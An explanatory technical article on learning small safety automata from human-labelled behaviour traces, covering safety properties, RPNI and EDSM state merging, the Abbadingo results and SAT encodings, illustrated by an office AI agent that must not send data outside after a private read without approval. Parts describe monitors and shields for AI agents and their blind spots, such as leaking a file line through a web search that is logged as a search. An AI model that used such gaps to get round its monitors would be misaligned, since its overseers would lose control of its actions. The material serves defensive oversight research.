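# Learning small safety automata from noisy and inconsistent human labels of behaviour

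## What is a safety automaton, and what does it mean to learn one from labelled behaviour?

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a record of behaviour one event at a time, and whose state after each event shows whether the behaviour so far has broken a rule. Computer scientists use safety automata to specify what a program or robot must never do, and to stop it before it does so. Usually an expert writes the rule first, as a logical formula or directly as a machine. This is hard, and the people who care most about a rule often have no training in formal logic. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, give this as a reason for learning a robot's task from recordings of earlier missions. In a related approach, people watch recorded behaviour and label each recording safe or unsafe, and an algorithm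 then looks for the smallest automaton that agrees with the labels. This is part of grammatical inference, the branch of computer science that reconstructs automata and grammars from example strings.

Suppose we track three actions of a software agent in an office: reading a private file (*r*), obtaining approval from a person (*a*), and sending a message outside the company (*s*). Its owners intend that after a private read, the agent must not send anything outside until it has obtained approval. The automaton for this rule has three states. It starts in *clear*, where *a* and *s* change nothing and *r* leads to *pending*. In pending, another *r* changes nothing, *a* leads back to clear, and *s* leads to *violated*. No event leads out of violated. So *ras* ends in clear, *rs* ends in violated, and *rars* also ends in violated, because the second read requires a new approval. Schneider (2000),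 in *Enforceable Security Policies*, drew an earlier, stricter automaton without approval, in which a program that has read a file may never send a message again.

### Traces and the events they record

A trace is a finite sequence of symbols, such as *rars*, that records one piece of behaviour. Raw recordings must be converted into this form. A recording of a tool-using language model contains messages, tool calls and error reports, while a recording of a robot contains positions and sensor readings. The event abstraction is the function that turns these recordings into symbols, and any information it drops is unavailable to the automaton.

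Watanabe and colleagues use a labelling function that maps each state of the robot's world to the set of statements true in that state. In their example, an underwater vehicle moves on a grid, and its trace records only whether it has come upon a shipwreck, a school of fish or a coral reef, so most positions map to the empty set. In the office example, the abstraction to *r*, *a* and *s* drops the text of the message, its addressee and what the approval was for. If the owners meant that approval for one file does not cover another, no automaton over these three symbols can express that rule.

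The mapping from actions to symbols must also be complete. Schneider points out that an automaton that forbids sending captures the informal rule only if every way of getting a message out produces the symbol for sending, and a large system may have many such ways, some of them obscure. For example, an agent that puts a line from a private file into a web search has sent something outside, even if its log records the action as a search.

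Engineers usually choose the symbols by hand, but an algorithm can also learn them. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns each step of a language-model agent's run into a structured record, then trains a projection that maps each record to one of a few event symbols, to predict whether the run will fail. The automata built from the resulting strings average between 5.0 and 32.3 states. On average they keep 90.9% of the predictive score of the neural network trained on the same events, so a small automaton can keep much of the predictive information in a messy log. Learned symbols make the automaton harder to read, though, because they have no fixed meaning and quite different actions may share one. Someone has to match a path through the automaton to the original log to find out what it represents.

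### What makes a rule a safety rule

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet of symbols $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state for every state and symbol. It accepts a trace if reading the trace from the start state ends in an accepting state, and rejects it otherwise. Many DFAs do not express safety rules. For example, if a DFA rejects exactly the traces with an odd number of messages, each further message reverses the verdict.

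The technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. Informally, a safety property says that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, worked out what a "bad thing" has to be like for this to make sense: nothing that follows can remedy it, and it happens at an identifiable point. In their definition an execution is an infinite sequence $\sigma$, and $\sigma_i$ is its first $i$ states. A property $P$ is a safety property if

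$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P .$$

Every execution that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation $\beta$ can repair. For finite traces, this means that if a trace $w$ is unsafe, then so is $wz$ for every continuation $z$. Equivalently, every beginning of a safe trace is safe.

A safety automaton is a DFA that guarantees this condition by having a single rejecting state that no transition leaves. It accepts safe behaviours and rejects unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it slightly differently, with a set of safe states that a run must never leave. Merging all the states outside that set into one rejecting state doesn't change which runs count as safe, because a run is already unsafe once it leaves the set.

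Safety automata cannot express some rules that people care about. Suppose the owners would forgive a message if approval arrived afterwards. Then *rs* is unsafe and *rsa* is safe. No safety automaton can classify both traces this way, although an ordinary DFA can.

Duties do not fit in a safety automaton either. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a travel manual under which an agent must check the distance before it books a trip. An agent that checks the distance and then stops has not broken this rule, so *MENTOR* adds a separate requirement that a booking eventually succeeds. This requirement is a liveness property, meaning that any finite sequence of actions can be extended to satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and a safety automaton covers only the safety property.

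Information flow is the difficult case for the office agent because whether a secret has leaked can depend on what the agent would have sent if the file had said something else, and a single trace does not show that. Schneider concludes that no monitor can enforce exactly the absence of information flow. Mechanisms that claim to do so enforce a stricter rule that implies it. The intended rule in the example is also stricter, since it forbids any outside message after a private read, even an order for printer paper.

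### Why the example needs three states

A deterministic automaton for this rule needs at least two states for histories that have not broken it, as well as one for histories that have. The empty history and *r* both obey the rule, but adding *s* to each gives *s*, which is safe, and *rs*, which is not. An automaton that was in the same state after the first two histories would also be in the same state after *s* and *rs*, so it would get one of them wrong. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957.

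Conversely, if no continuation is safe after one history and unsafe after the other, a single state can serve both. The histories *r* and *rr* can share a state, and so can *ra* and the empty history. Grouping all possible histories this way gives a set of classes, and by the theorem, the smallest DFA for a rule has exactly one state per class. The office rule has three classes: histories with no unapproved read outstanding, histories with one outstanding, and histories that already contain a violation. The number of states therefore measures how much of the past a machine must remember to apply the rule.

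An algorithm that learns from examples has labels for only a few continuations of a few histories, and it has to guess the labels of the rest.

### The learning problem

The sample is a finite set of labelled traces, $S = \{(w_1, y_1), \dots, (w_m, y_m)\}$, where each $y_i$ is "safe" or "unsafe". An automaton is consistent with the sample if it gives every $w_i$ the label $y_i$. The task is to find a minimal automaton, meaning a consistent safety automaton with as few states as possible.

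A safety automaton consistent with the sample exists whenever no unsafe trace equals a safe trace or is a prefix of one. One such automaton is a tree with a branch for every trace in the sample, where the unsafe traces lead to the violated state. This tree records the labels but does not generalise beyond them. Requiring the fewest states forces a learner to treat different histories alike, and so to classify traces that nobody has labelled.

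The learner needs unsafe examples. If every trace in the sample is safe, the one-state machine that accepts everything fits the sample, and no machine is smaller. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) cites Gold (1967) and Angluin (1980) for the more general theorem that no algorithm can learn finite automata in the limit from positive examples alone.

With both kinds of label, a small sample can be enough to identify the automaton. Suppose people have marked *ss*, *as* and *rras* safe and *rrs* unsafe. A machine with only one state besides violated cannot fit these labels, because all three symbols occur in safe traces, so all three would have to loop on that state and the machine would accept everything, including *rrs*. A machine with two such states has six transitions, each with three possible targets, which gives $3^6 = 729$ candidates. Exactly one of them agrees with the four labels,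 and it is the intended automaton.

If *r* looped on the start state, *rrs* would end wherever *s* ends, and *s* begins a safe trace, so the machine would wrongly accept *rrs*. *r* also cannot lead to violated, because *rras* is safe. So *r* leads to the second state. A second *r* must stay there, because returning to the start would make *rrs* safe and moving to violated would make *rras* unsafe. From the second state, *s* must lead to violated and *a* must lead back to the start. The traces *ss* and *as* fix the two remaining loops.

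Without *as* in the sample, three minimal automata fit the labels. They differ in what an approval does when nothing is pending. In one it changes nothing, as intended, in another it leads to the pending state, and in the third it is a violation. The last two reject traces that the intended rule allows, which are false alarms. The opposite error, accepting a trace that the rule forbids, is a missed violation. The two errors are not equally bad for enforcement. As Schneider observes, a stricter policy still enforces the weaker one, but it also forbids behaviour that nobody objected to, and in the extreme it forbids everything.

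Checking every candidate soon becomes infeasible. With five states besides the violated state, there are $6^{15}$ candidates, about 470 billion, and finding a minimal DFA is NP-hard in general.

It also matters what the labels record. Huang and colleagues train on end-of-run benchmark verdicts, which record whether the agent completed its task. When they checked one of their learned automata against five tool-use rules in a retail benchmark, they found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful. If all 265 runs had been labelled safe, 21 of those labels would have been wrong.

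The learning described so far is passive, meaning that the sample is fixed and the learner cannot ask for more. In active learning, the learner can make queries. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 uses membership queries (is *rras* safe?) and equivalence queries (is this automaton correct, and if not, which trace shows that it isn't?). *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) argues that such queries are expensive, slow or impractical for autonomous agents, since nobody can run a computer-use agent thousands of times against live interfaces to infer a model. Its proposed method learns from 2 to 10 recorded traces. If a person answers the queries, judging one more trace is easy enough, but confirming that a whole automaton is correct takes much the same skill as writing one, and people label recordings because they lack that skill or the time to use it.

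### Monitor, shield and product

The reason to choose an automaton over a learned classifier is what one can do with it afterwards, since either could tell safe recordings from unsafe ones.

The simplest use is as a monitor. In Schneider's construction, the program runs in tandem with a simulation of the automaton. Each step the program is about to take produces a symbol. If the symbol leads to a permitted state, the program continues; if not, the monitor terminates it. Schneider showed that mechanisms of this kind, which observe only the steps so far, can enforce only safety properties. Some safety properties are still beyond them, such as "No user waits longer than ten seconds", because a monitor cannot stop time from passing. A monitor can also enforce several rules together by running a small automaton for each and rejecting whenever any one of them rejects.

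*More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can suppress a single action, or insert others, and let the program continue, which is less blunt than terminating it. Such a monitor could hold back one of the office agent's messages until somebody has approved it, instead of killing the session.

A shield intervenes in an agent's choice of action. Alshiekh and colleagues attach theirs to a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and reward. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions at every step, while one placed after the agent replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. In the office, the list is *r*, *a*, *s* in clear and *r*, *a* in pending. This list is enough there because the agent causes every event itself and always has a harmless one available.

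When the environment also changes, a shield that blocks only the last step before a violation can act too late. The example in the 2017 paper is a water tank that holds 100 litres and takes in up to 2 litres per second while its valve is open. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it once the level is above 93 litres. To find such limits, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the safety automaton with a coarse automaton model of the environment, which gives 602 states for the tank, and treat the result as a game against the environment. The shield permits only those actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. They prove that this keeps the agent safe as long as the environment stays within the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a separate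 soundness result for settings in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set.

Researchers have since applied shields to language-model agents. Anand and colleagues build one shield per procedural manual and reuse it for every task the manual covers. They found that an agent can keep retrying a forbidden call if the shield only blocks it, so their shield also suggests a permitted next step. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that enforces ordering constraints while the model generates its actions, and reports 100% conformance in its own evaluation. In both cases the rule comes from a manual or a developer's specification rather than from people labelling recordings. These systems are evidence that enforcement works once somebody has the right rule, but they provide little evidence about whether labels would have produced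 it.

The third use is the product construction, which carries a rule into a new task. Suppose the office agent has to deliver a report to a client, and the task has three stages: no draft, draft ready, delivered. The stage alone does not settle whether the agent may send now. The pair of stage and automaton state does. The product consists of all such pairs, here $3 \times 3 = 9$, and each action moves both parts at once:

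$$(x, q) \;\to\; (x', \delta(q, e)),$$

where $x'$ is the next stage of the task and $e$ is the symbol that the event abstraction assigns to the step. A step without a symbol, such as writing the draft, leaves $q$ as it was. From (draft ready, pending), sending leads to (delivered, violated). Asking for approval leads to (draft ready, clear), and sending from there leads to (delivered, clear). A planner with instructions to avoid every pair that contains "violated" will find the detour through approval, though nobody has programmed it for this particular task.

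Reinforcement learning especially needs this because its standard methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A rule about the past breaks that assumption, and adding the automaton's state restores it. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses such a product. It translates a temporal logic specification into an automaton and finds the states from which no path leads back to acceptance. For every other state, it collects the conditions on transitions into those states and negates them to get the condition that keeps the agent safe. In the office automaton, this would give no restriction in clear and "do not send" in pending.

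Their agent then learns to estimate, for every action in the product, the expected reward and the lowest safety value that it will meet from then on. It takes the most rewarding action among those whose predicted safety stays above a threshold. The method uses a minimum because a hard rule depends only on whether the run ever becomes unsafe, which is easier to learn than the sum of expected costs over time that earlier methods use. Manganaris and colleagues deployed the method on a robot arm that had to reach goals inside a cluttered, cabinet-like space. Unlike a shield, the method doesn't need a discrete model of the environment, but it is somewhat less certain to prevent violations, because the agent respects the constraint only as well as it has learned to predict them.

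For a different task, such as scheduling interviews, we replace the stages and keep the automaton. Watanabe and colleagues argue that learned policies and reward functions transfer less well because they depend on the environment and robot used in training. Mistakes in the automaton also carry over to new tasks. If the learned automaton lacks the transition from pending to violated, every product built from it will treat an unapproved message as an ordinary step.

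## How do state-merging algorithms turn traces into an automaton?

A state-merging algorithm starts with a large automaton that stores only the labelled traces, then merges pairs of states as long as the result stays consistent with the labels. Each merge makes the automaton smaller and produces verdicts on unlabelled traces. This avoids checking every small automaton in turn, but the algorithm chooses merges one at a time, and the classical versions never undo one.

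### The prefix tree

State-merging algorithms start with a prefix tree, called an augmented prefix tree acceptor (APTA). It has one node for each distinct prefix of the traces in the sample, so traces that begin alike share a path until they diverge.

Suppose people have given five verdicts on the office agent's recordings: *s* safe, *r* safe, *rs* unsafe, *ras* safe and *rrs* unsafe. The tree for this sample has eight nodes: the root, which stands for the empty trace, and *r*, *s*, *ra*, *rr*, *rs*, *ras* and *rrs*. The root, *ra* and *rr* have no label because no labelled recording ends at those nodes.

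### Merging and forced merges

Merging two nodes means treating their histories as equivalent under the rule. A deterministic automaton has only one next state per symbol, so if both nodes have a child on the same symbol, those children must merge too, and the same applies to their children. In an example from *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025), one merge forces three more and reduces a six-node tree to two states.

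In the office tree, merging *r* with the root forces *rs* to merge with *s*. One is unsafe and the other safe, and no state can both accept and reject, so the algorithm cancels the whole merge. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price give the general test in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*: two states are compatible when no continuation leads from them to different labels. This is the Myhill–Nerode condition restricted to the continuations in the sample. A merge that passes the test may still be wrong if the sample lacks the trace that would reveal the difference.

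Only conflicting labels can block a merge, so a sample without unsafe traces blocks none. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, the merging algorithm EDSM (described below) received logs of language-model agents with no negative examples and collapsed every log to a single state. RPNI (also described below) left tens of thousands of states on several of the same datasets, but most of those runs hit a 120-second time limit, so the counts are probably for trees that the algorithm had only partly merged.

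A known rule can replace unsafe labels. Watanabe and colleagues learn a robot's task from only successful demonstrations and a safety automaton that an engineer has written. They tag each node of the prefix tree with the state that the safety automaton reaches on the same history, and merge only nodes with the same tag. They prove that the resulting automaton never accepts a trace that the safety automaton rejects. An owner who already knows part of a rule could fix that part in the same way and learn the rest from labels.

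### The red-blue procedure

Even a small tree has many pairs of nodes, so most implementations use the red-blue framework, in which red nodes are settled states of the final automaton and blue nodes are the next to be considered.

1. Colour the root red and its children blue. All other nodes are white.
2. Test blue nodes against red nodes, including all the merges that each test forces.
3. If a blue node is incompatible with every red node, colour it red. It is a new state.
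4. Otherwise, merge a blue node with a red node that it is compatible with.
5. Colour the white children of red nodes blue, and return to step 2. Stop when no blue nodes remain.

Each blue node is the root of a separate tree, because nothing has yet merged into the part below it. The algorithm can therefore compute the forced merges easily by walking down the blue tree and folding it into the red part. The framework leaves open which blue node to take first and which merge to choose if several are possible, and RPNI and EDSM differ in these choices.

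### RPNI: the first merge that fits

RPNI stands for regular positive and negative inference. Oncina and García published it in 1992. It goes through the candidates in a fixed order and accepts the first merge that causes no conflict. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) points out that the algorithm does not fully specify this order. A common choice, and the default in the software of von Berg and Aichernig, is to take shorter histories first and to go alphabetically among those of equal length. On the office sample, this gives seven tests:

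| Blue node | Red node | Labels that meet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | root | *rs* unsafe, *s* safe | conflict; *r* turns red |
| *s* | root | none, since the root has no label yet | merge; the root is now safe |
| *ra* | root | *ras* safe, root safe | merge |
| *rr* | root | *rrs* unsafe, root safe | conflict |
| *rr* | *r* | *rrs* unsafe, *rs* unsafe | merge |
| *rs* | root | *rs* unsafe, root safe | conflict |
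| *rs* | *r* | *rs* unsafe, *r* safe | conflict; *rs* turns red |

The three red nodes are the three intended states, with the root as *clear*, *r* as *pending* and *rs* as *violated*. The sample covers five transitions between them, all as intended.

Four transitions are missing. Three start in violated and can only be loops. The fourth is the transition on *a* from clear, which the engineer has to fill in by convention because no trace in the sample has an approval before the first read or after a message. Making it a loop gives the intended rule. Sending it to violated is the cautious choice for a monitor, but it turns every needless approval into a false alarm.

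RPNI's success here was also partly luck, because twelve three-state safety automata agree with these five labels. For instance, no trace in the sample continues after an initial *s*, so a transition on *s* from clear to pending would also be consistent with the labels. That transition would forbid the agent from sending two messages in a row. RPNI made *s* a loop only because it tests a merge with the root before a merge with *r*.

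### EDSM: the merge with the most evidence

A wrong merge that causes no conflict combines histories that belong in different states, and the labels of the combined state then permit some wrong merges and block some right ones later. Lang and colleagues describe right and wrong decisions as snowballing, which makes the early merges critical.

Rodney Price's evidence-driven state merging, or EDSM, therefore performs the merges with the most support first. To score a candidate, the algorithm works out all the merges that it forces, which gives a set of classes of nodes that would become single states. If a class $C$ contains $\ell(C)$ labels, the score is

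$$\text{score} = \sum_{C} \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } C \text{ contains both labels,} \\ \max(0,\ \ell(C) - 1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first label in a class of merged nodes sets the verdict for that class, and each further label tests that verdict. The score is the number of tests that the merge has passed. An earlier proposal counted all labels on traces through the two nodes, but Price realised that a label does not test the merge if the matching node on the other side is unlabelled.

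The office sample shows how merging can go wrong when there is little evidence. Merging *s* with the root scores 0 because the root has no label. Merging *s* with *r* scores 1 because both are safe, so EDSM chooses that merge. Later it merges *rs* with the still unlabelled root and ends with a two-state machine that agrees with all five labels. This machine rejects the empty trace. It also classifies *rs* as unsafe but *rss* as safe, so a second forbidden message makes an unsafe trace safe again.

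Every prefix of a safe trace is safe, so we can fix this by labelling the root and *ra* "safe" before merging starts. Then *rs* conflicts with both the root and *r* and becomes a separate state. EDSM first merges *ra* with the root, because that merge has the highest score, 2. Merging *s* with either the root or *r* scores 1, and if EDSM breaks ties in favour of the earlier node, it returns the same automaton as RPNI. The textbook algorithms learn arbitrary DFAs, so learning a safety automaton with them requires adding these labels and rejecting any merge that would let the automaton leave the violated state.

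How much evidence is enough? Suppose a run makes $m$ merges, each passes $t$ independent label checks, and each check has probability $p$ of exposing a merge that is wrong. In Price's estimate, the run makes no mistake with probability $d$ if

$$t = \frac{\log\left(1 - d^{1/m}\right)}{\log(1 - p)} .$$

A red-blue run that ends with $n$ states over an alphabet of $k$ symbols makes at most $n(k-1)+1$ merges, which is 65 for 64 states and two symbols. With $p = 0.5$, the confidence is about 93% with ten checks per merge and about 13% with five.

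The value of 0.5 suits automata in which half the states accept, but labels of behaviour are often much less balanced. If 95 out of 100 labels were safe and a wrong merge paired them at random, the two labels would agree about 90% of the time. Each check would have only about a 0.1 probability of exposing a wrong merge, and the same 93% confidence would need about 68 checks per merge. A thousand more recordings of harmless behaviour may therefore add less usable evidence than one would expect from their number.

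### The Abbadingo competition

The best-known test of these algorithms is Abbadingo One, a competition that Lang and Pearlmutter ran in the late 1990s. They generated random automata over two symbols, with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states, and made each state accepting or rejecting with equal probability. For each size, they drew training sets at four densities. To solve a problem, contestants had to label 1,800 unseen strings with 99% accuracy. They learned only whether they had succeeded, so they could not tune their programs on the test set.

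An older merging algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin could already solve the densest problems, so these served as practice. The table gives the number of training strings for the other twelve and the outcome:

| States in the target | Density III | Density II | Density I (sparsest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478, solved | 2,499, solved | 1,521, solved with extra search |
| 128 | 10,723, solved | 7,553, solved | 4,382, unsolved |
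| 256 | 28,413, solved | 19,834, solved | 11,255, unsolved |
| 512 | 87,500, solved | 60,000, solved | 32,500, unsolved |

Hugues Juillé first solved the four problems with 64 and 128 states at densities III and II, using a parallel search that needed a lot of computation. EDSM then solved every problem at those two densities, including those with the largest targets, but failed at density I. Juillé solved the smallest density I problem by adding a search over EDSM's first few decisions. The other three were still unsolved when Lang and colleagues wrote their report.

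EDSM's accuracy drops abruptly between densities II and I. On 100 new random instances of each problem, its median error was 0.4% or less for every target size at density II, but close to 50%, about the same as guessing, at density I. Price's estimate predicts this for the 64-state targets, where the best first merge scored 13 at density II and only 5 at density I. The algorithm returns a consistent automaton in both cases, which is worrying for anyone who learns a rule from labels.

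Small changes to the procedure can also have large effects. Juillé's version of EDSM turns every incompatible blue node red before it merges anything, so many candidate merges accumulate and at least one is likely to score highly. Reversing these two steps raised the median error on a set of 64-state problems from 0.4% to 39%. In another experiment, on 1,000 problems halfway between densities I and II, this version solved 311, while a slower one that considers merges between any two nodes solved 379. Running both and keeping the smaller automaton solved 423, so in that setting at least, the smaller of two consistent automata was more often the right one.

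All of this evidence comes from random machines with perfect labels. The thresholds do not apply directly here, because a safety automaton has a single rejecting state, people do not record behaviour uniformly at random, and the rules they have in mind probably have far fewer than 64 states.

### What the algorithms guarantee

RPNI provably finds the right automaton if the sample is good enough. A sample is characteristic for a rule if the algorithm returns the right automaton from it and from any correctly labelled sample that contains it. For RPNI, every DFA has a characteristic sample whose size is polynomial in the DFA's number of states, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Researchers call this property identification in the limit from polynomial time and data.

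Roughly, a characteristic sample has to exercise every transition of the target. For every two states that the algorithm might confuse, it must also contain the same continuation after both, labelled safe after one and unsafe after the other. If the learner fixes the loops on violated in advance and uses the order of tests above, the office sample lacks only a safe trace that begins with *a*, such as *as*. With that trace added, RPNI returns the target, however many more correctly labelled traces it receives.

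In practice, nobody can check whether a sample is characteristic without already knowing the target rule. If it isn't, RPNI still returns an automaton that agrees with every label, but this automaton may be wrong and need not be minimal. For example, RPNI returned three states for the five office labels, although the strange two-state machine also fits them. A safety automaton needs at least three states to fit these labels, but RPNI's search was not restricted to safety automata.

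Lang and colleagues cite a proof by Pitt and Warmuth that it is NP-hard to find a consistent DFA whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest, so no efficient merging order can do this for every sample unless P = NP. They also acknowledge that a malicious adversary can defeat EDSM. However, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin proved in 1973 that simple merging finds the smallest automaton when the sample contains every string up to a certain length. Real samples fall between these extremes, and there the evidence for EDSM is experimental.

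### State merging today

The framework has changed little since Abbadingo, and it is now easy to use. The open-source Python library AALpy originally concentrated on active learning, but von Berg and Aichernig added a general red-blue implementation in which the user supplies only a compatibility test and a score. RPNI needs no score, and EDSM takes a few lines of code. On an ordinary laptop, AALpy learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes, although its RPNI is about seven times slower than the version in the Java library LearnLib on the Abbadingo data. AALpy's example EDSM score counts merged nodes rather than labels, and the two counts agree only if every node has a label.

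The compatibility test can also use knowledge that the labels lack. In the library's car alarm example, the number of lock and door actions so far shows whether the car is locked and whether it is open, and the test forbids merging histories that leave the car in different physical states. Another example replaces the strict label check with a statistical one that tolerates some wrong labels. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) extends RPNI to a class of languages that finite automata cannot recognize.

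FlexFringe, a C++ library from Delft University of Technology, uses the same framework and offers more options. Its developers have recently worked on the problem that merges are final. In *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, Baumgartner and Verwer (2026) present an algorithm that learns from traces arriving in batches and can undo earlier merges when new data contradict them. It learns probabilistic automata from unlabelled traces, so it compares how often continuations occur instead of comparing verdicts. They found that being able to correct mistakes was crucial to good results with traditional merge tests, though their algorithm still performed slightly worse than one given all the data at once.

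Another response to unreliable merges is to learn several automata and let them vote. In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Adapting the EDSM Algorithm for Ensemble Learning*, Dumitru (2025) used FlexFringe to build groups of ten automata, either by adding random noise to the EDSM scores or by giving more weight to parts of the tree where earlier automata had made mistakes. He tested them on 100 datasets derived from software models. In the half with the smallest share of positive traces, 52% of the traces accepted by a single EDSM automaton were actually positive, compared with 66–67% for the groups. In the other half, the groups did worse than the single automaton, at 59–61% compared with 64%. Over all the datasets, both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5.

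The automata within a group differed far more than one might expect, given that they had all learned from the same labels. Even with the least noise, which lowered each score by at most 10%, two members disagreed on 37% of the test traces on average. A vote can reduce the effect of these differences, but the engineer still has ten automata to read, and their product has to track a state for each one.

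## How does SAT search find the smallest automaton that fits the labels?

SAT search guarantees that the automaton it returns is minimal, which state merging cannot do because it makes one merge at a time. SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. The method fixes a number of states and builds a formula that can be made true exactly when some automaton of that size agrees with all the labels. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the method adds a state and tries again. The first automaton it finds is minimal because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size, but ruling out a size can take a very long time.

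### How hard the problem is

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton with a given number of states can fit a labelled sample. Checking a proposed automaton against the sample is quick, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which attach their outputs to transitions and can be smaller than the equivalent DFA. They found problems in the published adaptations to DFAs and gave a correct proof for alphabets of two symbols, so the problem is NP-complete for DFAs too.

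Pitt and Warmuth also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a DFA whose size is at most a fixed power of the minimum, such as its square. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (2026) proves that the minimum-DFA problem remains NP-complete even when the sample is a single string with every prefix labelled, as when a person labels every step of one recording.

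These proofs allow any pattern of labels, whereas under a safety rule every extension of an unsafe trace is also unsafe. The search is still hard when restricted to safety automata. Take any sample for an ordinary DFA and add a new symbol, *c*. For each trace *w* in the sample, label *w* safe and give *wc* the label that *w* had. A safety automaton that fits the new labels must keep track of whether the DFA would accept *w*, because that determines whether *c* is a violation. A DFA with $n$ states fits the original sample exactly when a safety automaton with $n$ live states (states other than violated) fits the new one. An efficient method for safety automata would therefore solve Gold's problem efficiently too.

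These results describe how the worst case grows, but leave open how hard it is to find a rule with three or twenty states. If the numbers of states and symbols are fixed, so is the number of candidate automata, and the time needed to check them all grows in proportion to the size of the sample. A computer can try all 729 candidates for the office rule in an instant. With 19 live states and three symbols there are $20^{57}$ candidates, about $10^{74}$, so a search for the smallest automaton has to reject huge numbers of them at once. SAT solvers can often do this, but no theorem guarantees that they will on a given sample.

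### From graph colouring to a formula

Heule and Verwer's *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* describes the encoding that most later tools build on. It starts from the prefix tree and treats the task as graph colouring, an idea Coste and Nicolas proposed in 1997. Each colour stands for one state of the automaton, and colouring a tree node assigns that node's history to the state. Two nodes need different colours if merging them would lead to conflicting labels. If two nodes share a colour, their children on the same symbol must also share one, as with forced merges.

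For an automaton with $n$ states, the formula has three kinds of variables:

- $x_{v,i}$ is true if node $v$ has colour $i$.
- $y_{e,i,j}$ is true if symbol $e$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$.
- $z_i$ is true if state $i$ accepts.

Four types of clauses are enough. In the table, $p(v)$ is the parent of node $v$, and $e(v)$ is the symbol that leads from the parent to $v$. The counts are for three colours and the eight-node tree of the office sample from the previous section (*s*, *r* and *ras* safe, *rs* and *rrs* unsafe).

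| Clause | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| $x_{v,1} \lor \dots \lor x_{v,n}$ | Every node has a colour. | 8 |
| $x_{v,i} \Rightarrow z_i$ if $v$ is safe; $x_{v,i} \Rightarrow \neg z_i$ if $v$ is unsafe | A state agrees with the labels of its nodes. | 15 |
| $x_{p(v),i} \land x_{v,j} \Rightarrow y_{e(v),i,j}$ | The colours of a node and its parent determine a transition. | 63 |
| $y_{e,i,j} \Rightarrow \neg y_{e,i,k}$ for $j < k$ | A transition has only one target. | 27 |

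This makes 113 clauses over 54 variables. The $y$ variables keep the formula manageable for larger trees. Each node only has to agree with the transition table, so the formula's size grows as $n^2|V|$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. Without the $y$ variables, the formula would need clauses for every pair of nodes with the same incoming symbol, and its size would grow as $n^2|V|^2$. For 1,000 nodes and ten states, that is on the order of 100 million clauses instead of 100,000.

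Heule and Verwer also add clauses that follow from the others or do not affect whether a solution exists. For example, they require that each node has at most one colour, that every transition has a target, and that a node's colour follows from its parent's colour and the transition between them. These clauses can let the solver infer more from each choice it makes. When its choices lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause that excludes that combination from the rest of the search, which can eliminate many automata at once.

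The complete procedure is a loop:

1. Look for a clique in the tree, a set of nodes in which every two conflict. Its members all need different colours, so its size is a lower bound for $n$.
2. Build the formula for $n$ states and run the solver.
3. If the formula is satisfiable, read the automaton off the $y$ and $z$ variables and stop.
4. If it is unsatisfiable, increase $n$ by one and return to step 2.

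If the solver runs out of time at one size and succeeds at the next, the automaton it finds may not be the smallest. This is a practical risk because proving that no automaton of a given size fits the labels takes longer than finding one that does. In Heule and Verwer's experiments, satisfiable formulas took between a few seconds and five minutes, and unsatisfiable ones between a minute and an hour.

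On the office sample, the loop stops too early, at two colours. One colour is impossible because the sample contains both labels, but two are enough for the machine that EDSM also produced. The solver has correctly found the smallest DFA, but it isn't a safety automaton, because it accepts *rss* and rejects the empty trace, which is a prefix of *rss*. To get a safety automaton, we have to add to the formula the requirement that every prefix of an accepted trace is also accepted.

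### Restricting the search to safety automata

Reserve colour $n$ for the violated state and add the clauses

$$\neg z_n, \qquad z_i \ \text{ for } i < n, \qquad y_{e,n,n} \ \text{ for every symbol } e .$$

Clauses restrict the search to safety automata by making "violated" the only rejecting state, with all its transitions leading back to it. Each of these clauses fixes the value of one variable, so the restriction simplifies the formula.

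Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) published these safety clauses in *DFAMiner*, as part of an encoding for parity games, which are two-player games used in program verification. Heule and Verwer's encoding does not contain them. Five other constraints in the DFAMiner encoding depend on the structure of parity games. One makes the highest-ranking symbol return every live state to the start, which would make no sense for most rules about behaviour. Using only the safety clauses on labelled behaviour is an adaptation that Dell'Erba and colleagues did not test.

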